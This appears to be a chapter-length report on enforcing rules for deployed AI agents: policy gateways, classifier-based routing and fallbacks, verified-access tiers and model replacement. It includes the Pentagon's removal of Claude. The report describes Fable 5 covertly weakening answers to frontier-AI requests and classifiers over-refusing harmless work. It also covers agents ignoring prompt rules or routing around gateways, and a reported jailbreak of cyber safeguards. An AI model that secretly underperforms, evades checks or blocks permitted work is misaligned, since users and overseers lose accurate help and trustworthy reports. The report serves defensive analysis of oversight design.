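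Kaptein and colleagues propose rules that take the earlier steps into account. Each rule receives four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the step it proposes next, and a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that the proposed step breaks the rule. If the rules return p₁, p₂ and so on, the engine combines them into

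v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

and then lets the step proceed, pauses it for a hint or human approval, or blocks it, depending on thresholds that the organisation chooses. Most rules are much simpler than this suggests and return only 0 or 1. The engine doesn't have to reread the whole history each time either, because it can keep a short summary, such as the most sensitive data the agent has touched and whether anyone has given approval.

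The formula can push an email over the blocking threshold even when every rule gives it a low score. If ten rules each return 0.05 for the same email, v is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, so an organisation that blocks at 0.3 would stop it. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The formula also treats the rules as independent, and ten rules about the same email are unlikely to be independent.

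The paper is more persuasive on what counts as enforcement. Enforcement requires that no action can happen without a verdict, for example by having the mail server accept messages only from the gateway. An instruction in the system prompt doesn't count, because the agent can ignore it, and neither does a check the agent has to request, because the agent can skip it. Even with a gateway, an agent that can write and run its own code may find another route, so the operator also has to restrict what that code can reach.

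Kaptein and colleagues present no experimental results. They describe a product from Kyvvu, a company where at least two of them work. Agents call the product's engine before each step, which counts as enforcement by their own definition only if the surrounding software makes the call unavoidable. They also say that the product's scores indicate severity and are not yet tested probabilities.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file that accompanies an agent and lists the actions it may take, those it may not, and those it must escalate to a person. The file also specifies what to log, which exceptions apply and when they expire. An automatic validator checks the file's structure, including whether the dates are in order and whether each rule uses a permitted verdict. Mavračić wrote example cards for banking, medical triage and military planning, and checked that they passed.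 This proposal also lacks measurements from a running system.

A valid card can still contain rules that leave gaps or conflict. The banking example allows low-risk payments of up to 2,000 to existing payees and escalates payments of 1,000 or more to new ones. None of the rules printed in the paper covers a low-risk payment of 500 to a new payee, and a payment with a location mismatch can fall under both the "allow" rule and the "escalate" rule. Mavračić's structural checks would find neither problem, but the kind of analysis available for Cedar could. He leaves translating the cards into Rego or Cedar and combining several jurisdictions' rules for future work. The cards also need a gateway or similar enforcement point, because otherwise the agent reads its own card and decides whether to comply.

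*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes an attempt to automate rule-writing. A language model reads a company's design documents, extracts the security rules and sorts them into a draft for engineers to review. The approved text then becomes a prompt for a second model, which judges an AI agent's inputs and outputs. Kholkar and Ahuja tested the method on two internal applications at Pure Storage, the storage company where they worked, and compared the drafts with rules written by security engineers. The best model found 53% of the rules for a human-resources application and 19% for a security-operations one.

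The enforcement test used 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application. The best model, GPT-4o, judged between 68% and 73% correctly. The best performers in both tests date from 2024, so current models would probably do much better. The main weakness of the process is that a reviewer who reads only the draft can correct a badly worded rule but won't notice a missing one. A higher score would reduce this weakness but not remove it, so somebody still has to compare the draft with the original documents.

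VeriWeave, the system from Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, has the most extensive tests of the four. It applies rules in the order deny, review, allow, and sends any action that no rule covers to a person. A rule can also require specific evidence. For example, releasing new software might require an approved change ticket, which no number of less relevant documents could replace.

On 60,000 synthetic cases, VeriWeave chose the right verdict 98.9% of the time and never allowed something it should have stopped. The cases came from the same logic that the system implements, so a high score was likely. The tests with parts of the system removed are more informative. Without the rule that denial takes precedence, the system wrongly allowed 21% of all cases, and without the evidence check it wrongly allowed 29%.

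The rule engines VeriWeave, OPA and Cedar were tested on 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people with relevant experience classified the scenarios separately and agreed on every one, judging that 80 should be allowed, 20 reviewed and 50 denied. Each engine matched them on 120 and wrongly sent permitted actions to review in the other 30. The engines performed identically because their rules were equivalent and overly cautious. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small language model, matched the two people on 146 and allowed nothing that it should have stopped. On this evidence, the choice of engine matters much less than the quality of the rules, although 150 constructed scenarios and two annotators can't show how any of these systems would perform in a real company.

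### Terms that no attribute captures

Many laws depend on facts that are harder to establish than a job's location. The EU's AI Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list if they pose no "significant risk of harm", and Colorado's law applies only if a tool's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision. A request to the recruiting assistant contains no field for either. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of legal language open texture. His example was a rule banning vehicles from a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles and roller skates.

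In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, which translated a large part of the statute into rules that a computer could run. Conditions about dates, birthplaces and parents suited the method well, but terms such as "good character" still needed human judgement.

Even rules that look exact can leave a lot of room for interpretation. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits using the same driving data. Their programs issued very different numbers of tickets, partly because the researchers told some programmers to follow the letter of the law and others its intent. Nirujan and colleagues found a similar difficulty in their review of AI systems and named it the "Policy-to-Code Gap". Principles such as fairness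 don't specify what to measure or when to intervene, and people in the same organisation interpret them differently.

Code can settle the clear cases and send the hard ones to a person, as the Colorado rule does. But somebody still has to write the rule that identifies a hard case. If the engine allows whatever no rule covers, an unforeseen hard case will pass without review. VeriWeave avoids this by making review the default, which creates more work for reviewers.

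This review work can become a safety problem. In the test on EU and Austrian law, the engines sent 20% of all cases to review unnecessarily. At that rate, an assistant with 1,000 requests a day would create ten hours of unnecessary review daily if each review took three minutes. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that overloaded staff may bypass the check or approve requests mechanically, and they recommend monitoring waiting times and needless reviews. Kaptein and colleagues raise a similar concern about reviewers who must read long blocks of text under time pressure. If reviewers approve requests mechanically, people who read the logs could believe there was far more human oversight than there was.

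A language model could help with part of the judgement, and Gemma's result is encouraging. The engine could treat the model's output, for example "probably more than a trivial factor", as one more attribute and use it to decide which requests need human review. A written rule would still determine the final verdict, and an auditor could rerun it as long as the log includes the model's output.

Lawyers can also replace a vague term with an exact one of their own. The employer might decide that a ranking is always more than a trivial factor if the recruiter sees it before reading the job applications. The code then enforces the company's interpretation of the law, which a regulator or court may later reject. For that reason, Sharma and Kunkel have compliance staff write and approve each obligation before any software turns it into a check. If a court rejects that interpretation, engineers can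 correct one rule instead of searching the code of every application, and they can use the log to find which past requests depended on the old rule.

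## Routing requests and restricting capabilities

A gateway can allow, deny or hold a request, or send it to a different model, which engineers call routing. Companies mostly use routing to save money, but it can also be a safety control. If one model is dangerous in some field and another isn't, a router can send requests in that field to the other model and leave the rest of the service running.

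### Choosing among permitted models

Suppose the recruiting employer has three models to choose from. The figures are invented.

| Model | Data it may receive | Cost per 1,000 requests | Score on the employer's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hosted model | Ordinary applicant data | $40 | 94% |
| Small hosted model | Ordinary applicant data | $4 | 86% |
| Model on the employer's servers | All data, including health data | $12 | 82% |

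For each request, the router first removes every model that the rules exclude. It then picks the cheapest remaining model that is good enough for the task. An interview invitation goes to the small model, and a comparison of forty applicants goes to the large one. A request that mentions an applicant's disability goes to the model on the employer's own servers, even though it is the weakest of the three. The router has to apply the rules first because, if it combined cost, quality and legality in a single score, a model's high quality could outweigh a legal prohibition on using it.

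If 800 of every 1,000 ordinary requests are simple enough for the small model, the employer pays $11.20 per 1,000 requests instead of $40. But the router has to estimate how hard a request is before any model has answered it. If it underestimates the difficulty, the recruiter gets a poor shortlist that looks no different from a good one.

A fallback is the model used when the first choice is unavailable or not allowed, and it has to satisfy the same rules. If the employer lists the large hosted model as the backup for its own servers, the assistant will send health data to an outside company the first time those servers fail.

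To turn this router into a safety control, the operator has the first step also determine whether the request falls in a dangerous category. Unlike a job's location, this isn't recorded in a database, so a safety classifier has to estimate it from the request's text.

### How Claude Fable 5 diverts requests

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers (distillation). When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that over 95% of sessions involved no fallback. It also acknowledged that it had tuned the classifiers strictly enough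 that they flag some harmless requests, because it wanted to release the model quickly.

The arrangement works only if the second model is too weak to help an attacker much but still good enough for everyone else. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports a test that suggests how much the fallback helps ordinary users. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure.

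A model that is a safe substitute in one field may be unsafe in another. In the benchmark tests for Fable 5.1, flagged biology tasks went to the newer Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity tasks still went to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Opus 5 would be a poor fallback for cybersecurity because it has its own classifiers for that field, which also fall back to Opus 4.8. An operator therefore has to review its fallbacks whenever it upgrades one.

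Companies that build on Fable through Anthropic's programming interface, or API, have to set up more of this themselves. A flagged request is refused unless the developer has turned on fallback. Anthropic's technical guide *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API returns the refusal as a successful response, so a monitoring system that only counts errors will miss it. Developers can name up to three fallback models or accept Anthropic's default, which Anthropic can change. An employer whose rules permit only certain models should name them.

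Suppose the employer uses the recruiting assistant to hire a penetration tester, who attacks computer systems with their owners' permission to find weaknesses. The applicants' CVs are full of hacking terms. If the assistant assesses each CV in a separate request, the classifier might flag only some of them, so that the stronger model assesses some applicants and the weaker model assesses the rest. The employer should log the model named in each response, since a rejected applicant in Colorado may ask for an explanation.

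A fallback can also affect later requests. The API stores which model took over a conversation for about an hour and usually sends later requests straight to that model, to avoid paying for attempts that the classifier would probably block again. So a recruiter who first asks about the penetration testers and then about accountants in the same conversation may still be talking to Opus. Switching models partway through also costs more because the second model must process the whole conversation from the start. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for the extra charge.

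### Why a good classifier stops so many harmless requests

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the benign ones.

- Harmful requests: 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 100, of which the classifier catches 99
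- Benign requests: 999,900, of which it flags 5%, or 49,995
- Share of flagged requests that are harmful: 99 / 50,094, or about 1 in 506

The service therefore diverts about 50,000 benign requests to stop 99 harmful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each of the 99 could do and on what happens to the 50,000. Sending them to a slightly weaker model may be justified if it prevents one serious attack on a hospital, but refusing them would drive many customers away.

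Fable's false-alarm rate per request is probably well below 5%, because Anthropic's launch figure counts sessions, and a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and each request had a 0.25% chance of a fallback, about 4.9% of sessions would include at least one fallback. At a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, the example would have only 2,500 diverted benign requests, and about 1 in 26 flagged requests would be harmful.

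Fallback rates also vary widely between users, which an average doesn't show. Artificial Analysis, which tests models, saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. The reported rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. A novelist might therefore never see a fallback, but at launch Fable would have answered very few of a biologist's questions.

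Screening requests in two stages can reduce false alarms. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes this design in Opus 5, where a probe checks the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second check. In the invented example, the second check would see only the 50,094 flagged requests, about 5% of traffic. Even if it cost twenty times as much per request as the first, it would only double the total cost of screening. If it cleared 90% of the benign requests and still flagged 98 of the harmful ones, the number of benign requests diverted would fall from about 50,000 to about 5,000.

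In practice, the 99% in the example is harder to measure than the 5%, because users complain about false alarms but attackers don't report their successes. Developers have to rely on tests. Before launch, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours attacking Fable's classifiers in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure the share of harmful requests that the classifiers miss in daily use.

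The example also treats each request separately. Somebody who made 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An operator can reduce this risk by looking for suspicious patterns across requests and banning the accounts behind them. For that reason, Anthropic announced at launch that it would keep all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days.

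### Tightening a gate and redrawing it

An operator can make a gate stricter by lowering the classifier's threshold, the score above which the system blocks or diverts a request. Here are three possible settings for the same invented classifier:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Benign requests diverted, of 999,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95 | 9,999 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 49,995 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 199,980 |

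Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 diverts another 150,000 benign requests to catch one more harmful request. That might be sensible for a day during an emergency but intolerable for a year. The change involves a single number, which a good control plane should be able to distribute in minutes, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how long this takes.

Anthropic describes its own setting as a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks to be more confident of catching the harmful ones. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

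- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which Fable 5's classifiers should always block
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), which they block because Anthropic cannot yet tell who is asking
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, many of which fall inside the margin
- Benign uses, such as debugging, which they should allow but sometimes block by mistake

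Anthropic can widen or narrow the margin, and for Fable 5 it made the margin larger than for any earlier model.

Changing the threshold can't fix every problem. If a new technique makes harmful requests look ordinary, the classifier might score them at 0.1, and a threshold low enough to catch them would divert almost every request. Developers then have to retrain the classifier on new examples so it can distinguish the two, which takes much longer than changing the threshold.

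Researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, and the US government responded on 12 June 2026 with an export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend the model. By 30 June, the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also caused more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic argued that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do.

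The 99% applies to one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle the next one. The 18 days included investigating the report and working with the government as well as retraining, which may have been much quicker on its own. But the whole period matters to the public, who couldn't use the model until it ended.

Making a gate narrower has taken longer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, then released a more precise classifier on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the work took "several weeks". Staff rewrote the rules defining allowed content, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked the result. In testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly reach Fable, while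 those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus.

An 85% cut in the invented example would reduce false alarms from about 50,000 to 7,500, so that 1 in 77 flagged requests would be harmful instead of 1 in 506. The scope of Anthropic's own figure is less clear, because the company applied it to all biology-related fallbacks in its August announcement but only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine in September. A cut in fallbacks is an improvement only if the classifier still catches nearly as many harmful requests as before. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content, but doesn't give a rate.

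In September Anthropic also changed the cybersecurity restrictions on Fable 5.1. Users of its coding tool, Claude Code, could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but still bars it from writing exploits for them. The 60% figure therefore overstates how much better the classifier became at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

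These cases suggest that in an emergency an operator can reasonably start by lowering the threshold or diverting a whole category of requests, accept the false alarms, and then retrain the classifier so that it can narrow the restriction again. Anthropic followed much the same order with biology, though by choice and before launch. It has also promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind. No public case yet shows how long such a deployment takes.

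The first step could fail if the fallback model lacks capacity. If the threshold in the example drops from 0.5 to 0.3, that model receives four times as many diverted requests. Anthropic's API doesn't attempt a fallback when the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit on that model, so the user gets a refusal. An operator that plans to divert a whole category of requests in an emergency has to reserve enough capacity beforehand.

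Deployers may not notice when a developer retunes a classifier, because the model's name can stay the same. An application that passed its tests in May could then start receiving refusals in June. Deployers could detect the change quickly by running a fixed set of harmless test requests every day, including some that are close to what the classifier blocks.

### Restricting capabilities by user

Better classifiers can't completely solve the problem of dual use, because a penetration tester and a criminal may type the same words. The difference is who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, and the text can't prove either. Developers have therefore started to check users' identities and give some of them looser safeguards.

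OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders has two tiers. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, gave approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main model, without its system-level cyber guardrails, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Many defenders had been complaining of frequent refusals from the leading models. Sol could still refuse some requests under Blue, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, because an operator can turn off an external classifier for one customer but not refusals the model learned in training. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, therefore offers separately trained models. One of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests in testing.

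OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-6 Astra, more tightly. The model came out in September 2026 and was the company's first at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses to write even proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI at first reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers, with wider access through Daybreak Blue to follow, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version trained for vulnerability research, to selected Daybreak Red customers. By default, this version accepts API requests only from approved networks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*). This gives some protection if somebody steals a customer's password or key.

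Anthropic relies more on changing the safeguards around a single model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, its current pair, are still the same underlying model, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that only vetted organisations can use the Mythos version. Security teams apply through a programme with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Maximum number of users | Target time for review |
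|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

Applicants for the upper tiers have to show evidence such as professional certifications or past test reports. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access together with the US government. Some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data, remain prohibited in every tier.

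Access of this kind takes longer to grant than to remove. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The system already removes the special access from all of a developer console customer's workspaces if the customer exceeds its tier's user limit, until the number of users comes down. Two days is fast for vetting but far too long for a security team blocked in the middle of an attack, so an organisation that may need a tier should apply well in advance.

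Biologists have waited longer than security teams. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers could join an access programme within weeks. By August it had enrolled its first participants, but most professional biologists were still limited to Opus models. The Life Sciences Verification Program now takes applications and gives its members Mythos with looser biology safeguards but all other safeguards in place. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is similar but accepts only institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI selects them based partly on their biosafety and security controls.

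OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company also trained Astra so that its refusal boundary can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. Because it did this training in advance, OpenAI can now apply the stricter boundary account by account. It hasn't said how accurately it identifies risky accounts or whether users learn that it has flagged them.

All of these restrictions do some harm to safety as well as to convenience. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI acknowledged the limits will prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. The company also warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt long agent tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. An unattended agent could therefore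 halt halfway through a job, so the deployer needs a way to detect this and resume or undo the work.

### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with one restriction that worked differently from the others. When it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, it deliberately gave weaker help without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety testing, and estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

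Researchers and developers found the paragraph within hours. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling". The policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopoly (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Some critics were safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

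Secrecy can make the restriction harder to evade, because rule-breakers can learn from visible refusals which requests the classifier detects. Anthropic said that it wanted to avoid helping the actors most willing to violate its terms. But secrecy also harmed honest users well beyond the 0.03% of requests (about 300 in a million) that the restriction would affect. Users could not tell which requests those were, so they had reason to doubt every disappointing answer about machine learning, including those that were the model's best effort. An engineer who received bad advice about a training program could spend days looking for a mistake in her own code.

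The day after launch, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the restriction visible, and a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic's technical guide now lists AI development among the categories that produce an open refusal. The reversal shows that a company can change a safety policy within a day under enough pressure, but Goldman doesn't report how long Anthropic took to change the running system.

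Even the announced fallbacks were easy to miss at first. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so professional testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

Hidden limits would be especially troublesome in an emergency, when an operator has to confirm that a new restriction works everywhere. If the restriction diverts requests to another model, engineers can check it by sending a test request through each gateway and reading the name of the model that answered. If it weakens the answers without disclosing it, the model name stays the same and the answers still look plausible, so engineers have to judge from the quality of the text whether the restriction is in effect.

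## Replacing a model and rolling one back

An operator sometimes has to stop using a model entirely, rather than divert some of its requests, because its supplier retires it, a government bans it or an update makes it worse. The operator can then substitute a different model or roll back to an earlier version of the same one.

### Why connecting a new model is the easy part

Many suppliers accept requests in the same format, so engineers can often connect an application to a new model by changing a name, an address and a key. This shared programming interface fixes how the application sends text and how the answer comes back, but not what the answer contains. Suppose the recruiting employer loses its large hosted model and connects another company's model the same morning. Several things could still go wrong:

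- The engineers spent months adjusting the system prompt to the old model. They may have added "be brief" because the old model rambled, and the new one may now leave out its reasons for a ranking.
- The new model may use tools differently, for example by searching for forty applicants one at a time, or by answering without searching at all.
- The application expects a bare list of names and scores. A friendly sentence before the list can stop the program that reads it.
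- The new model may refuse to comment on gaps in a CV, which the old model always discussed.
- The employer may have fine-tuned the old model, which means training it further on the employer's own examples. The effects of that training are in the old weights, so the new model needs its own training run, and the employer can do this only if it kept the examples.

The assistant's document search may depend on a model too. Many systems turn each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and find relevant documents by comparing the lists. Lists from two models aren't comparable, so replacing the embedding model means reprocessing the whole archive.

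In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and tried to run the answers exactly as delivered. The share that ran fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the fall came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code, which a person would have ignored but which stopped the code from running.

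In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2024), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed details that don't affect a prompt's meaning, such as spacing and punctuation, and compared models' accuracy on the same tasks. For one small model, Llama 2 13B, the best and worst formats differed by up to 76 percentage points. Current models are probably much less sensitive to formatting. But the study also found that how well a format worked on one model only weakly predicted how well it worked on another, so months of prompt tuning may help little after a switch to a new model.

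Reliability lost when a model is replaced can often be restored. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a business search tool, Tursio, which became less consistent as its makers moved it through successive GPT models. They redesigned the prompts, checked them against a fixed set of tests and reported that they had fully restored the lost reliability. This is one company's account of its own product, but it suggests that the test set matters as much as the new prompts, because without it the team could not have known when to stop revising them.

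### Cases that used to work

Even a better model can break things. A regression is a case that worked before a change and fails after it. Suppose the employer has 100 test cases with known correct answers. The old model gets 90 right, the new one gets 92 right, and both are right on 85:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Old model wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
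| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The average score rises from 90% to 92%, yet 5% of all cases break, or about 1 in 18 of those that used to work. The team can't calculate this from the averages, because the same two scores are compatible with regressions on anywhere from 0 to 8% of all cases, depending on how far the two models' mistakes overlap. To find the number, the team has to run both models on the same cases and compare the answers one by one.

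The five regressions may also be concentrated in one group of people. If 10 of the 100 cases involve applicants with foreign degrees and all five regressions are among them, the new model fails on half of that group's cases, which would be easy to miss in the average. An employer might accept five clumsy summaries but would have good reason to reject a model that misreads foreign degrees.

Regressions are especially harmful when people have learned where a system is reliable. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). Participants in an online game repeatedly decided whether to accept an AI system's recommendation, and gradually learned when it tended to be wrong. An update that made the system more accurate could still make the human and the system perform worse together if it introduced errors in situations where people had learned to trust the system.

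Developers can reduce regressions during training. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues trained a small add-on for a new model so that it would stay closer to the old model on cases the old one got right. This cut regressions by up to 40% in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. A deployer that rents a model usually cannot do this, and a developer has little reason to make its model compatible with a competitor's.

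Deployers depend on testing, which can miss rare failures. If 1% of cases break, a team needs about 300 test cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Small failure rates also add up for agents. If each of the 20 steps in a task has an independent 1% chance of a malformed tool request, about 18% of tasks will contain at least one.

### Keeping a second model ready

A warm standby is a second model that the operator keeps tested and under contract so that it can take over within hours. For the recruiting employer, the standby would need a signed contract, security approval, working API keys, its own version of the system prompt, recent results on the employer's tests and enough reserved capacity. The employer could send it perhaps 2% of ordinary requests to check that all of this still works.

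In an invented example, maintaining a standby model takes two days of an engineer's time a month at $800 a day, or $19,200 a year, and an annual security review adds $15,000, for a total of $34,200. Losing the main supplier would stop the assistant for fifteen days without the standby and one day with it. If each day of lost service costs $20,000, the standby saves $280,000 each time the employer needs it, so it is worth paying for if the chance of losing the supplier is more than about 12% a year, or once in eight years. Reserved capacity could raise the cost a lot, so a small employer might settle for a slower or weaker model that covers only the most important tasks.

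The right standby depends on why the first model might become unavailable. An older model from the same company can be used if an update is faulty, and would probably have been enough in June 2026, when the export-control order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. It wouldn't help if a customer banned the company. Two suppliers that rent servers from the same cloud provider could both fail at once, and a popular standby may run short of capacity when thousands of customers switch to it on the same day.

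### The Pentagon removes Claude

The Pentagon had no warm standby when it decided to remove Claude. Anthropic had met the department's requirements for classified networks in late 2024, and until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, under a contract that Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) puts at up to $200 million. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that in mid-February a senior administration official was already considering a break with Anthropic, but conceded there would "have to be an orderly replacement".

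On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and gave the Pentagon six months to phase the products out. The Pentagon formally designated the company in early March, "effective immediately" (Toropin, Associated Press, 2026). CBS News reported from an internal memo that the removal covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. The same memo allowed exemptions only for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

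Most of the dates below come from *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) by Breaking Defense, which obtained several of the memos. The last row comes from *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban, with six months to comply |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders removal within 180 days, by 2 September |
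| 2 April | A second, nearly identical memo restarts the 180 days and moves the deadline to 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order, less than a page long |
| 9 July | The Air Force's research laboratory formally tells contractors to report every use by 1 August and remove it by 1 September |
| 10 September | Under Secretary Emil Michael says "about 90%" of the work has moved |

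The laboratory's notice came 98 days into the second 180-day period, although some contractors had heard earlier. They then had about three weeks to find every use of Claude and another month to remove it. The Pentagon therefore spent much of its time deciding on instructions and passing them on, and a gateway would not have made that faster. Hegseth's announcement barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but the Pentagon later narrowed the ban to their work on defence contracts.

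Swapping the model itself was apparently quick. Scientific American puts it at minutes, and a source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on secure networks, told the magazine that it was "simple to swap out the models". The surrounding work was slower, because staff had to disconnect each integration separately and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, called software changes there "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

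OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. More than three months later, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). A warm standby would have provided a model that was already tested, as well as a signed contract.

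Contractors had a harder time finding every use of Claude, because software companies often build on each other's products and a contractor may not know that one of its applications relies on it. Breaking Defense points out that just making an accurate inventory is a complex task. The Pentagon's own agencies also continued to use Anthropic's models for a while. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, lost access to Mythos 5 only in June. Anthropic had released that model more than three months after the ban.

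Nobody has published the date when Maven, the Palantir system that the military uses in planning strikes, stopped using Claude. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Three days later a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October only that Claude had "already been replaced". The colonel may have been describing a policy rather than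 a completed switch. If so, Maven probably moved off Claude in stages between late April and the summer.

Sankar also said that the replacement had no operational impact, and Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both men have an interest in the switch looking easy, since Sankar credits the ability to change models for Palantir's commercial growth and Michael led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. Neither gave test results, so outsiders can't tell on how many tasks performance got worse. Kahn worried that people who had learned to check for Claude's typical mistakes could overlook the different mistakes of its replacement, which is much like what Bansal and colleagues found.

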